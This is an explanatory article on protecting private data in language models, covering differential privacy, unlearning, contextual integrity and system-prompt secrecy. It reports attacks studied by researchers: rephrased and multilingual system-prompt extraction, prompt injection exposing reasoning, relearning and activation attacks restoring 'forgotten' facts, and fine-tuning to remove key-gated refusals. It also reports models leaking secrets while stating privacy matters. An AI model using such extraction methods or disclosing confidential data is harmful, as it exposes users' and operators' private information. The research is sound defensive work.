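It also weakens quickly with repetition. Blanking out *k* records one at a time multiplies the factor *k* times, so the limit becomes *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>, and the allowance for δ grows too. For the same account number, VaultGemma's settings give these limits:

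| Records containing the number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 1 in 18 million |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | About 1 in 2 |

These are upper limits, and the real chance could be far lower. But with ten copies the guarantee provides almost no protection, which is why Carlini and colleagues call differential privacy ineffective for highly duplicated data.

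The protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as a record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) defines a record as a sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Email is especially hard to protect because every reply may quote the messages before it. A company fine-tuning on customer mail would do better to treat each customer's entire correspondence as one record, but it would then have to hide a much larger contribution from each customer.

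### How private training works

Models learn from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to the weights that would most improve the model's predictions on an example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and this is how a single record can leave a recognisable trace. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes each training step as follows:

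1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, *C*, by shrinking it to length *C* without changing its direction.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add random noise to the total, in proportion to *C*.
6. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

In a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If *C* is 1, clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). Each example can then change the total by at most 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Software adds up the small amount of information that could leak at each step to calculate ε and δ for the whole run.

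Larger batches help because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal from many examples adds up. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches that averaged about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. This is similar in size to the most that one sequence could contribute, but tiny compared with the total when half a million sequences push the model in the same direction. The model can therefore learn patterns that many sequences share, but very little that appears in only one.

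To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues sampled about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. They found no exact matches and no versions within 10% of the original, while every earlier Gemma model and Gemma 3 had memorised a detectable amount. With no matches in about a million samples, the true rate for passages like these is unlikely to be above about 3 in a million. The test doesn't rule out leaks of the most heavily repeated text, because a random sample may contain very little of it.

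The loss of utility was large. GPT-2 in this comparison is a model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma used the older architecture and data of Gemma 2. Even so, Sinha and colleagues put private training about five years behind ordinary training. VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3 1B in open-ended writing. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average factual accuracy of 39.5% for VaultGemma's short texts on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. A method that keeps a model from memorising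 rare secrets will also tend to keep it from learning rare facts, because training handles both in much the same way.

Training an ordinary model first and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes less compute. For the email assistant, this would protect the customer mail, which may be the only data the company is responsible for. The original training data would remain as exposed as before, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can mislead people.

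### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss is a much cheaper way to reduce memorisation, though it comes with no mathematical guarantee. In ordinary training, the loss measures how well the model predicts every token from the ones before it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) proposes leaving some tokens out:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

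*G<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if token *x<sub>i</sub>* counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. With *k* = 4, about one token in four is left out. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output differ from the original.

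The method must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would learn from one copy the tokens it skipped in another. It therefore decides whether to skip each token using a fixed calculation on the tokens just before it, typically 13.

Small uncertainties compound over a long passage. Suppose training skips one token in three, and the model gives each skipped token a probability of 0.95 and each memorised token 0.999. It would reproduce a 16-token passage 75.3% of the time, compared with 98.4% after ordinary training. For a 300-token passage, the figures would be 0.5% and 74%.

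The goldfish loss is better suited to novels than to personal details. A skipped digit in a phone number is much harder to guess than a skipped word in a sentence, but a short secret may contain no skipped tokens. If each token had an independent one-in-four chance of being skipped, a four-token phone number would have no skipped tokens 32% of the time. If the number appeared in several emails after different words, the method could also skip different digits in each, and the model might learn the whole number by combining them.

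The goldfish loss works well for long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports an independent test on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which saw the same books up to 128 times. Given 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the goldfish loss continued most passages for 500 tokens with an overlap score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect copy. With the goldfish loss, the score stayed below 0.4 and performance on standard benchmarks was comparable. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a test on models with 70 and 405 billion parameters that left half the tokens out of the loss. Exact copying fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training set. It rose slightly in the larger model as training went on, probably because that model had already memorised the missing tokens from Wikipedia during its original training, and the goldfish loss can't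 remove what a model already knows.

### Giving memorised text its own neurons

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) instead lets the model memorise, but only in a part of the network that the developer can remove. Every sequence of training text uses the model's shared neurons, which are small computing units inside its layers. Each sequence also switches on its own fixed selection from a separate pool of memorisation neurons. The shared neurons tend to learn general patterns because these appear in many sequences. A repeated passage switches on the same few memorisation neurons each time, so they can store its exact wording without interference from other text. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

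In small experiments on simple children's stories, a normally trained model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly. A model with its memorisation neurons removed predicted them much less well, and this held across a range of model sizes. The method stopped working when each sequence switched on too large a share of the pool.

It also needs to recognise a repeated passage every time to switch on the same neurons. When half the labels were inconsistent between copies, it isolated the memorised text much less effectively. This is a serious problem for email, where the same paragraph may appear in an original message, a quoted reply and a forwarded message with a new signature. The goldfish loss handles such copies better because it depends only on the nearby words.

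### Blocking exact copies

A developer can also filter a model's output as it is generated, without changing the training. The filter compares the text with an index of the training data and makes the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a match of a certain length. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built an efficient filter of this kind that blocked every exact match, but the model still leaked memorised text in slightly altered form. Prompts asking for a small change of style got past the filter, and sometimes the original prompts did too.

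A filter that blocks only exact copies of memorised text can miss leaks, because a model that has memorised a passage usually gives high probability to close variants too. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model produced the exact continuation 14.3% of the time, and two versions that differed by only a few tokens 14.8% and 6.7% of the time. A filter that rejected the exact copy would still let one of those two through in about 21% of attempts. If the filter instead made the model pick another word, some of the blocked copies would become near-copies. In the paper's sample of Wikipedia, 2.57% of passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B when near-copies counted, compared with 1.42% for exact copies alone.

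Near-copies are a particular problem for private data, because it can leak without being reproduced word for word. A stranger can use a phone number just as easily if the spaces are in different places.

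## Can private data be removed from a trained model?

Methods that limit memorisation during training, such as the goldfish loss and memorisation sinks, can't help a company that has already trained its model on customers' mail. Suppose a customer asks the company to delete her phone number. The company could train the model to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for the number, try to remove the number from the weights, or train the model to give it only to authorised staff. People describe all three as making a model forget, but only the second, if it works, protects the number from someone who has a copy of the weights.

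### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models to give a harmless answer in place of a sensitive one. They used general-knowledge questions to stand in for private facts. In each run they picked five answers to suppress, such as "Rudyard Kipling", and collected 16 questions that had each answer. They replaced the answers to these 80 questions with "I don't know". The other 85% of the training examples were ordinary questions with their correct answers.

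They then asked LLaMA 7B new questions with the same five answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 7.0%, while its accuracy on other questions barely changed (49.9% before and 49.8% after). Without the ordinary examples, accuracy on other questions fell to 11.8%.

The sanitised model also responded with "I don't know" to 10.2% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering. This did little harm, because the share of wrong answers fell by about the same amount. A bigger concern is that 18.7% of its responses to the suppressed questions were neither correct nor "I don't know". If the question were about a phone number, the model might generate one that belongs to somebody else.

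The extraction test used a handful of prompts about Julius Caesar and people close to him. The sanitised model revealed none of the names, but nobody searched for more effective prompts. Extraction would therefore be harder for someone who can only send prompts, though ordinary questions still got the answer 7% of the time. The study gives no reason to expect protection against someone who has the weights, because the training only rewarded a different answer.

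### How unlearning works

Unlearning has a more ambitious goal, which is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Let *Y* be the secret answer, θ the weights after training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

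where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the customer's number had ended in 7 instead of 4, the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so developers use approximate methods. They usually start with a forget set of examples to remove and a retain set of examples to preserve. Ordinary training lowers the loss, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. A common version, gradient difference, also trains normally on the retain set:

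$$\text{loss} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant α sets the weight of the retained examples. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep making the model worse at predicting the forget set long after the secret has become unlikely, which damages the model's other abilities too. In Ishibashi and Shimodaira's comparison, gradient ascent without a retain set left LLaMA unable to answer any of the general-knowledge questions.

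Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids some of this damage. It adapts the DPO loss by keeping the rejected response and dropping the preferred one:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r(y)\big)$$

As before, *r*(*y*) measures how much more or less likely response *y* has become since training began. The push against *y* weakens as the secret becomes less likely. Its strength is 2σ(β*r*(*y*)), which starts at 1, as in gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, the strength falls to 0.24 once the log-probability of the secret has dropped by 20, and to 0.04 after a drop of 40.

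Other methods change the model's internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set. For other text, it keeps them close to their original values.

TOFU, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests unlearning on 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model has no information about them until researchers fine-tune it on the answers. The researchers then have it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and compare it with a model trained without those authors. For each question they calculate a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to the right one. A statistical test called Kolmogorov–Smirnov then measures the largest gap between the two models' distributions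 of ratios. The unlearned model scores well if the test finds no significant difference between them.

In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that TOFU only examines direct answers to questions. They argue that a model could score well by refusing to answer, even if someone could still recover the fact another way.

### Answering only with a key

Some private information has legitimate uses, so a company may want to restrict access to it rather than remove it. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer protected questions only when the system prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens. DPO training favours a full answer over a refusal when the key is present, and the refusal when it is absent. The method uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, for a legitimate purpose.

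They tested three Llama models on medical questions and on TOFU's fictional authors, with 10% of those authors protected. The key worked well for authorised users. With the key, Llama 3 8B's answers about the protected authors scored 0.976 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.983 after ordinary fine-tuning. The models' general ability hardly changed.

The models were less reliable at refusing. Llama 3 8B behaved correctly on 94.75% of the TOFU questions, but answering every question, with or without the key, would have scored 90.91%, because most of the questions called for an answer. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Llama 3 8B answered about 11% of the protected questions without the key, compared with about 17% for Llama 2 7B and 1% for Llama 2 13B. On medical questions, the rate was below 1% for all three. A whole subject may be easier to recognise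 than 20 names among 200, and a single customer's phone number is more like one of those names than a whole subject.

To test security, Liu and colleagues tried random wrong keys of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But guessing was unlikely to work, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>45</sup> keys. An attacker limited to prompts would be more likely to try a jailbreak or obtain the key, and the tests covered neither. SudoLM also deliberately leaves the information in the weights. An attacker with access to the weights could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, much as fine-tuning made models reproduce memorised novels in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

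### Recovering "forgotten" facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether an attacker allowed several guesses could recover deleted facts. They counted a fact as exposed if it appeared among the attacker's 20 candidates, because a phone number is hardly private once an attacker has a short list containing it. They deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J using ROME, which edits the weights in a single layer.

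Attacks with access to the weights recovered 38% of the deleted facts, and 18% with only one guess. The model's final output no longer contained the answer, but traces of it remained in earlier layers. Rephrasing the questions recovered 29% without access to the weights. The facts were simple and had one-token answers, such as the name of a country, so an attacker might have guessed some of them anyway.

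Patil and colleagues then designed a defence that also removes the answer from the intermediate layers. It reduced the success rate of the best attack that uses the model's weights from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrased questions still worked 28% of the time. A defence can therefore stop an attacker who has the weights and still fail against someone who can only ask the model questions. Training on rephrased questions didn't help unless the edits were strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

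Deeb and Roger studied an attacker who holds the weights and already knows some of the forgotten facts. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when one event happened does not reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the untrained facts had to come from information still in the weights. They measured

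$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The methods had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

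Those facts came from the model's original training. The results were better for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Guessing alone would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so little information seems to have survived with the first two methods. This is somewhat encouraging for a company that added customer mail through fine-tuning, but it comes from a single dataset. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger left the birthdays in one half of the network and trained the other half to hide them. Retraining then raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

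Other attacks require access to the weights but no knowledge of the forgotten facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one that changed a model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. The attack restored accuracy on supposedly unlearned biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident.

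### A test on invented personal records

K-Bench, from September 2026, comes closer to the problem of the customer's phone number. Yu and colleagues invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. They fine-tuned three models on all the records, then tried to make them forget 1,000 of the people. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on only the 4,000 people to be retained. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

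| Model | Recall when asked directly | Right option out of four | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.9% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.3% | 59% | 0.3% |
| Gradient difference | 3.4% | 61% | 12.8% |
| NPO | 52.4% | 95% | 90.0% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 57.1% | 95% | 90.0% |
| Never trained on the secrets | 3.0% | 11% | 90.0% |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference nearly eliminated direct recall but ruined the model. NPO and "I don't know" training preserved utility, but models trained either way could still nearly always pick the secret from a list of four. An attacker who has narrowed a birthday down to a few dates could exploit this through prompts, especially if the service reveals the probability the model assigns to each answer. Yu and colleagues also got the NPO model to reveal the complete secret for 17% of the queries by requesting a summary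 instead of asking directly.

TOFU's statistical test correctly rejected all of these methods, so the benchmark's score was not misleading in this case. The results also depended on the model. On Mistral 7B, NPO reduced direct recall to 4.0% and the multiple-choice score to 40%, while utility fell from 91.0% to 85.1%. These results are much closer to the comparison model's, which were 4.8%, 14% and 91.6% respectively.

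Yu and colleagues also ran 20 published methods on all three models, using each model as an agent with tools. None demonstrably removed the secrets. Many stopped the agent from working properly, which can look like forgetting if a test only counts leaks. FLAT, the best method on Llama, broke the agent on the other two models. However, most methods ran with shared training settings instead of their own, so better tuning might improve some results.

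The only approach that selectively stopped the leaks left the weights unchanged. It recognises questions about a protected person and scrambles the embeddings of that person's name before the model processes them. On Llama, the share of queries that leaked a secret fell from 68.2% to 0.3%, and the model revealed information about other people as often as before. This helps against someone sending prompts through the company's service, although the test used a fixed set of questions and did not adapt them to the defence. Someone running their own copy of the weights could leave the scrambling out.

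### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why it is not enough for a model to behave as if it had forgotten. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still contained something useful that did not show in its outputs.

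A model that started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs did not have this advantage, and picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and it suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result into a fresh model, which copies the old model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, this made the unwanted ability much harder to restore.

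Distilling into a completely fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the repair from

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ<sub>suppressed</sub> stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning, *N* is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. α now controls how much of the old weights to discard, from none at 0 to all at 1. With higher values, the unlearning was harder to reverse, but the model took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data did, using 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining.

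The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, where the goal was to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. UNDO made relearning harder, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training did.

These experiments removed abilities rather than private facts, which are attacked differently. Someone who wants a model to speak Korean can train it on Korean text, but someone looking for a phone number doesn't have the number to train on. Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker knows some records and wants others, is closer to the privacy problem, but UNDO has not yet been tested this way. Distillation also adds no obvious protection against prompts. If the unlearned model still reveals a number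 when someone rephrases the question, the new model may learn to do the same.

*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports a test more like Deeb and Roger's. The method adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating every number separately. The test measured how easily the forgotten answers came back after each unlearned model was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten data. With NPO as the unlearning objective, the spectral version stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. This result is promising against an attacker who holds the weights, although a stronger attacker might have more than a tenth of the data or train for longer.

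If the customer's number entered the email assistant's model only through fine-tuning, it is simpler for the company to go back to the model it started from and repeat the fine-tuning without her mail. This takes far less computation than repeating the original training, and the new weights never contain her number.

The company would still have to delete her number from its mailboxes and databases. When Yu and colleagues put secrets in Llama's context or in records it could search, tests of the model's weights did not detect them, but the agent revealed them in 22–86% of queries.

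## Can a model keep confidential what is in its context?

The email assistant needs private information to do its job, such as an address to arrange a delivery or the text of a contract to answer a question about it. Differential privacy and unlearning don't help, because this information arrives in the context with each request. The model has to use the information and judge who may receive it. Even without an attack, it can disclose too much in an ordinary reply.

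### When it is proper to share

Researchers usually define good judgement about what to disclose using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

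Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a parcel to her doctor. The assistant may give the courier the doctor's address, which is needed for the delivery, but not the reason she is seeing the doctor. If a stranger emails to ask where her doctor works, the assistant should withhold the same address, because it would reveal where she goes for treatment. Whether the assistant should share the address depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

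A list of forbidden words can't express this rule. An instruction hierarchy isn't enough either, because it only ranks who may give the assistant orders. The owner may tell the assistant to message the courier, but her order doesn't specify what the message should contain.

### Models that state the rule and break it

In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models keep information confidential, using ConfAIde, a benchmark with four tiers of increasing difficulty. In the easiest tier, the model rates how sensitive different types of information are, and GPT-4's ratings agreed closely with people's.

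The third tier has 270 short stories. In each, someone tells a friend a secret, and the friend later has a reason to pass it on, such as comforting another person with the same illness. The model is told to consider privacy norms and write what the friend should say. Human judges favoured revealing the secret in only nine stories. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted a story as leaked if any of ten responses gave the secret away. By that measure, GPT-4 leaked 22% of the secrets and ChatGPT leaked 93%. But when asked directly whether sharing the secret would be acceptable, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer only 4% of the time.

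In the hardest tier, which is closer to office work, a group discusses a colleague's secret before she joins the meeting, along with something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The model then writes a summary for all of them. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of summaries and left out the shared information in 10%. ChatGPT revealed the secret in 57% and left out the shared information in 27%. Asking the models to work step by step made leaks slightly more common and omissions much more common. Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's reasoning for the stories in which it leaked the secret, and about half the time the reasoning included a statement that privacy was important.

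Newer models still have this problem. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the findings of CIMemories, a benchmark that gives models a long-term memory with more than 100 facts about each invented user. GPT-5 wrongly disclosed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. A single test can therefore badly understate what an assistant will reveal over months of use. When prompts stressed privacy, models shared either everything or nothing.

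### Rewarding proper disclosure

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models to make this judgement. GPT-4 wrote 729 examples set in areas such as healthcare, finance and family life. Each example contains a task, a recipient and a mixture of personal details. The task requires sharing some of the details, and the norms of the setting rule out sharing others, but the text doesn't indicate which are which.

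The model first reasons about whether each detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and then writes its message. A program searches the message for keywords and calculates the reward:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

*A* is the set of required keywords, *D* is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks those that appear in the message. A response in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose the courier needs four details and the context also contains two private ones. A message with all four and one of the private details scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An empty message and a message with all six details both score 0, so the model gains nothing by refusing or by sharing everything. Reinforcement learning then favours responses that score above the average for the same task.

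In the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B withheld every restricted detail in 75.0% of examples kept out of training, up from 46.9%, and included every required detail in 67.2%, up from 62.5%. It did both in 48.4%, up from 29.7%.

Lan and colleagues also used PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark with longer contexts and tools, where another model scores helpfulness from 0 to 3. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results. The reasoning prompt in the table asks an untrained model to assess each detail before answering:

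| Model | Leaks, untrained | Leaks, reasoning prompt | Leaks, trained | Helpfulness, untrained | Helpfulness, reasoning prompt | Helpfulness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

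Training reduced leaks by about a third for three of the models and left their helpfulness almost unchanged. Llama appears not to have improved, but it started with few leaks partly because it was often unhelpful. The dissertation reports that leaks fell from 38.9% to 29.4% when only Llama's helpful responses are counted.

It is impressive that a few hundred synthetic examples had this effect on a quite different test. But three of the four trained models still leaked something in about a third of their responses, which is far too often for an assistant with access to someone's mail. The keyword reward is also crude, because a message that mentions an appointment at a cancer clinic could reveal a diagnosis without containing the restricted word. The tests measured careless disclosure, so they don't show how the trained models would respond to someone trying to extract the information.

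It is also unclear how much of this needs training. Microsoft describes a prompt called PrivacyChecker, which makes a model list each flow of information and decide whether to allow it. On PrivacyLens, it lowered GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%. Ghalebikesabi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, also got strong results on form-filling by prompting leading models to reason about contextual integrity. The step-by-step prompt in ConfAIde was much vaguer, which may explain why it failed. Nobody has compared PrivacyChecker with Lan and colleagues' training on the same models.

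Agents leak more often when they use live tools. With an ordinary privacy prompt, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of PrivacyLens cases that involved two tools. When Microsoft rebuilt the benchmark with live tools such as Gmail, the rate rose to 24.3%. Using PrivacyChecker lowered the live-tool rate to 6.7%.

### Private data in written reasoning

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models write before they answer. They gave models invented user profiles and asked whether to share a certain detail in a given situation, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. In the prompt, they told the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning.

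The models almost never used placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.4% of cases, and no other model did in more than 1.2%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained private data. In most of the leaks that Green and colleagues examined, the model wrote down the private detail while reasoning about whether to share it.

This does no harm if nobody unauthorised can read the reasoning. However, pieces of the reasoning appeared in the final answer 5.6% of the time on average. Attackers could also extract it with a simple prompt injection, which in 24.7% of cases revealed at least one private detail that an attack on the system prompt had not.

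Longer reasoning reduced leaks in models' answers but put more private data in the reasoning. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers free of improper disclosures rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern with confidential records about other people. Switching on reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in the answer or the reasoning. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

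Green and colleagues tried replacing private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, this raised the privacy score by about 3 percentage points and lowered utility by about 8. In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to follow instructions inside their reasoning. They report gains of up to 51.9 percentage points on privacy tests, again with some loss of utility. Models can therefore learn to control what they write in their reasoning, though prompting alone rarely achieves this.

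### Why telling a model to keep its prompt secret is weak

Sometimes the private text is the system prompt itself. A company may have spent months refining it, and a competitor with a copy could imitate the product. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction as a leak if it has the same meaning as the prompt, even if the wording differs or the attacker assembles it over several conversations.

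Developers can instruct a model never to reveal its prompt, but that instruction is more text in the same context, and following it means suppressing an ability the model needs. A model has to repeat parts of its context to quote a document or extract its main points. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Can't Steal Nothing* that developers can't remove this ability without ruining the model, so they can only train it to refuse requests that look like extraction. By avoiding the usual wording of such requests, Cao and colleagues obtained system prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, as well as stored information about the user from GPT-4o.

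*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested whether 363 models would obey an instruction to keep a secret. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character code and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, tried to obtain the code through conversation. It succeeded against 296 models and failed against 50, and the other 17 were unusable. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, most often French.

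A model failed if the agent succeeded even once, and the list included many small and specialised models as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The code had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a bank password. But the 50 models that passed resisted only the techniques the agent tried, so the test does not show that they are secure.

### Replacing the prompt with a vector

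Cao and colleagues propose taking the system prompt out of the context altogether. Their method, SysVec, replaces the text with a trained vector, which software adds to the model's activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's activations at that layer, *v* is the vector, and α sets its strength. Training adjusts only *v* and leaves the model's weights fixed. To produce the training data, the model answers each of 800 sample questions twice, once with the written system prompt and once without it. A version of the DPO loss then trains the vector to make the model favour the answer given with the prompt, so that the vector reproduces the prompt's effect on the model's behaviour.

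They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five real system prompts that had leaked from ChatGPT applications. GPT-4o scored how closely the text an attacker obtained matched the real prompt, from 1 for least similar to 10 for most similar. The hand-written attack in this table is the most effective one against each undefended model, and the optimised attack is PLeak, which searches for effective wording on the attacker's own copy of a model:

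| Model | Hand-written, written prompt | Hand-written, SysVec | PLeak, written prompt | PLeak, SysVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.77 | 3.44 | 6.14 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.43 | 3.56 | 7.53 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.44 | 3.68 | 7.19 | 1.40 |

Adding a warning to the written prompt barely helped. With Llama 3, the best hand-written attack still scored 7.85. Llama 3 also followed the original instructions about as well with SysVec as with the written prompt. GPT-4o rated it 7.32 with the vector, 7.35 with the written prompt and 3.49 with neither.

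SysVec protects the wording of a prompt better than it protects what the prompt does. A chatbot that runs fantasy games reveals that role in every reply, so an attacker can always infer something about its instructions. Cao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who had the same model, knew where the vector was inserted and could see the probabilities behind each response. After 5,000 queries, the attacker had trained a copy of the vector that scored 6.89 for following the original instructions, compared with 7.80 for the real one. Converting the copy back into text worked poorly, scoring 3.35, partly because the conversion method could not produce a text as long as the prompt.

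The method is also inconvenient because every change to the prompt requires more training. Training a vector took about 27 minutes on one high-end GPU, though starting from the old vector reduced the time by nearly half in one test. A developer can add an urgent instruction as ordinary text, but the method doesn't protect that text. The developer must also have access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models through an API generally don't provide.

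More importantly, SysVec suits fixed instructions about how to behave. The owner's mail changes every day, and the assistant needs its exact contents, so the mail has to stay in the context.

### Should a model ever hold a password?

A password seems easier to protect than a doctor's address, because the assistant should never tell it to anyone. A developer can train for this directly, as OpenAI did with IH-Challenge's secret-keeping tasks. The live email agent kept its secret through 6,000 attempts, which suggests that it can be hard to extract a secret from a strong model with clear instructions.

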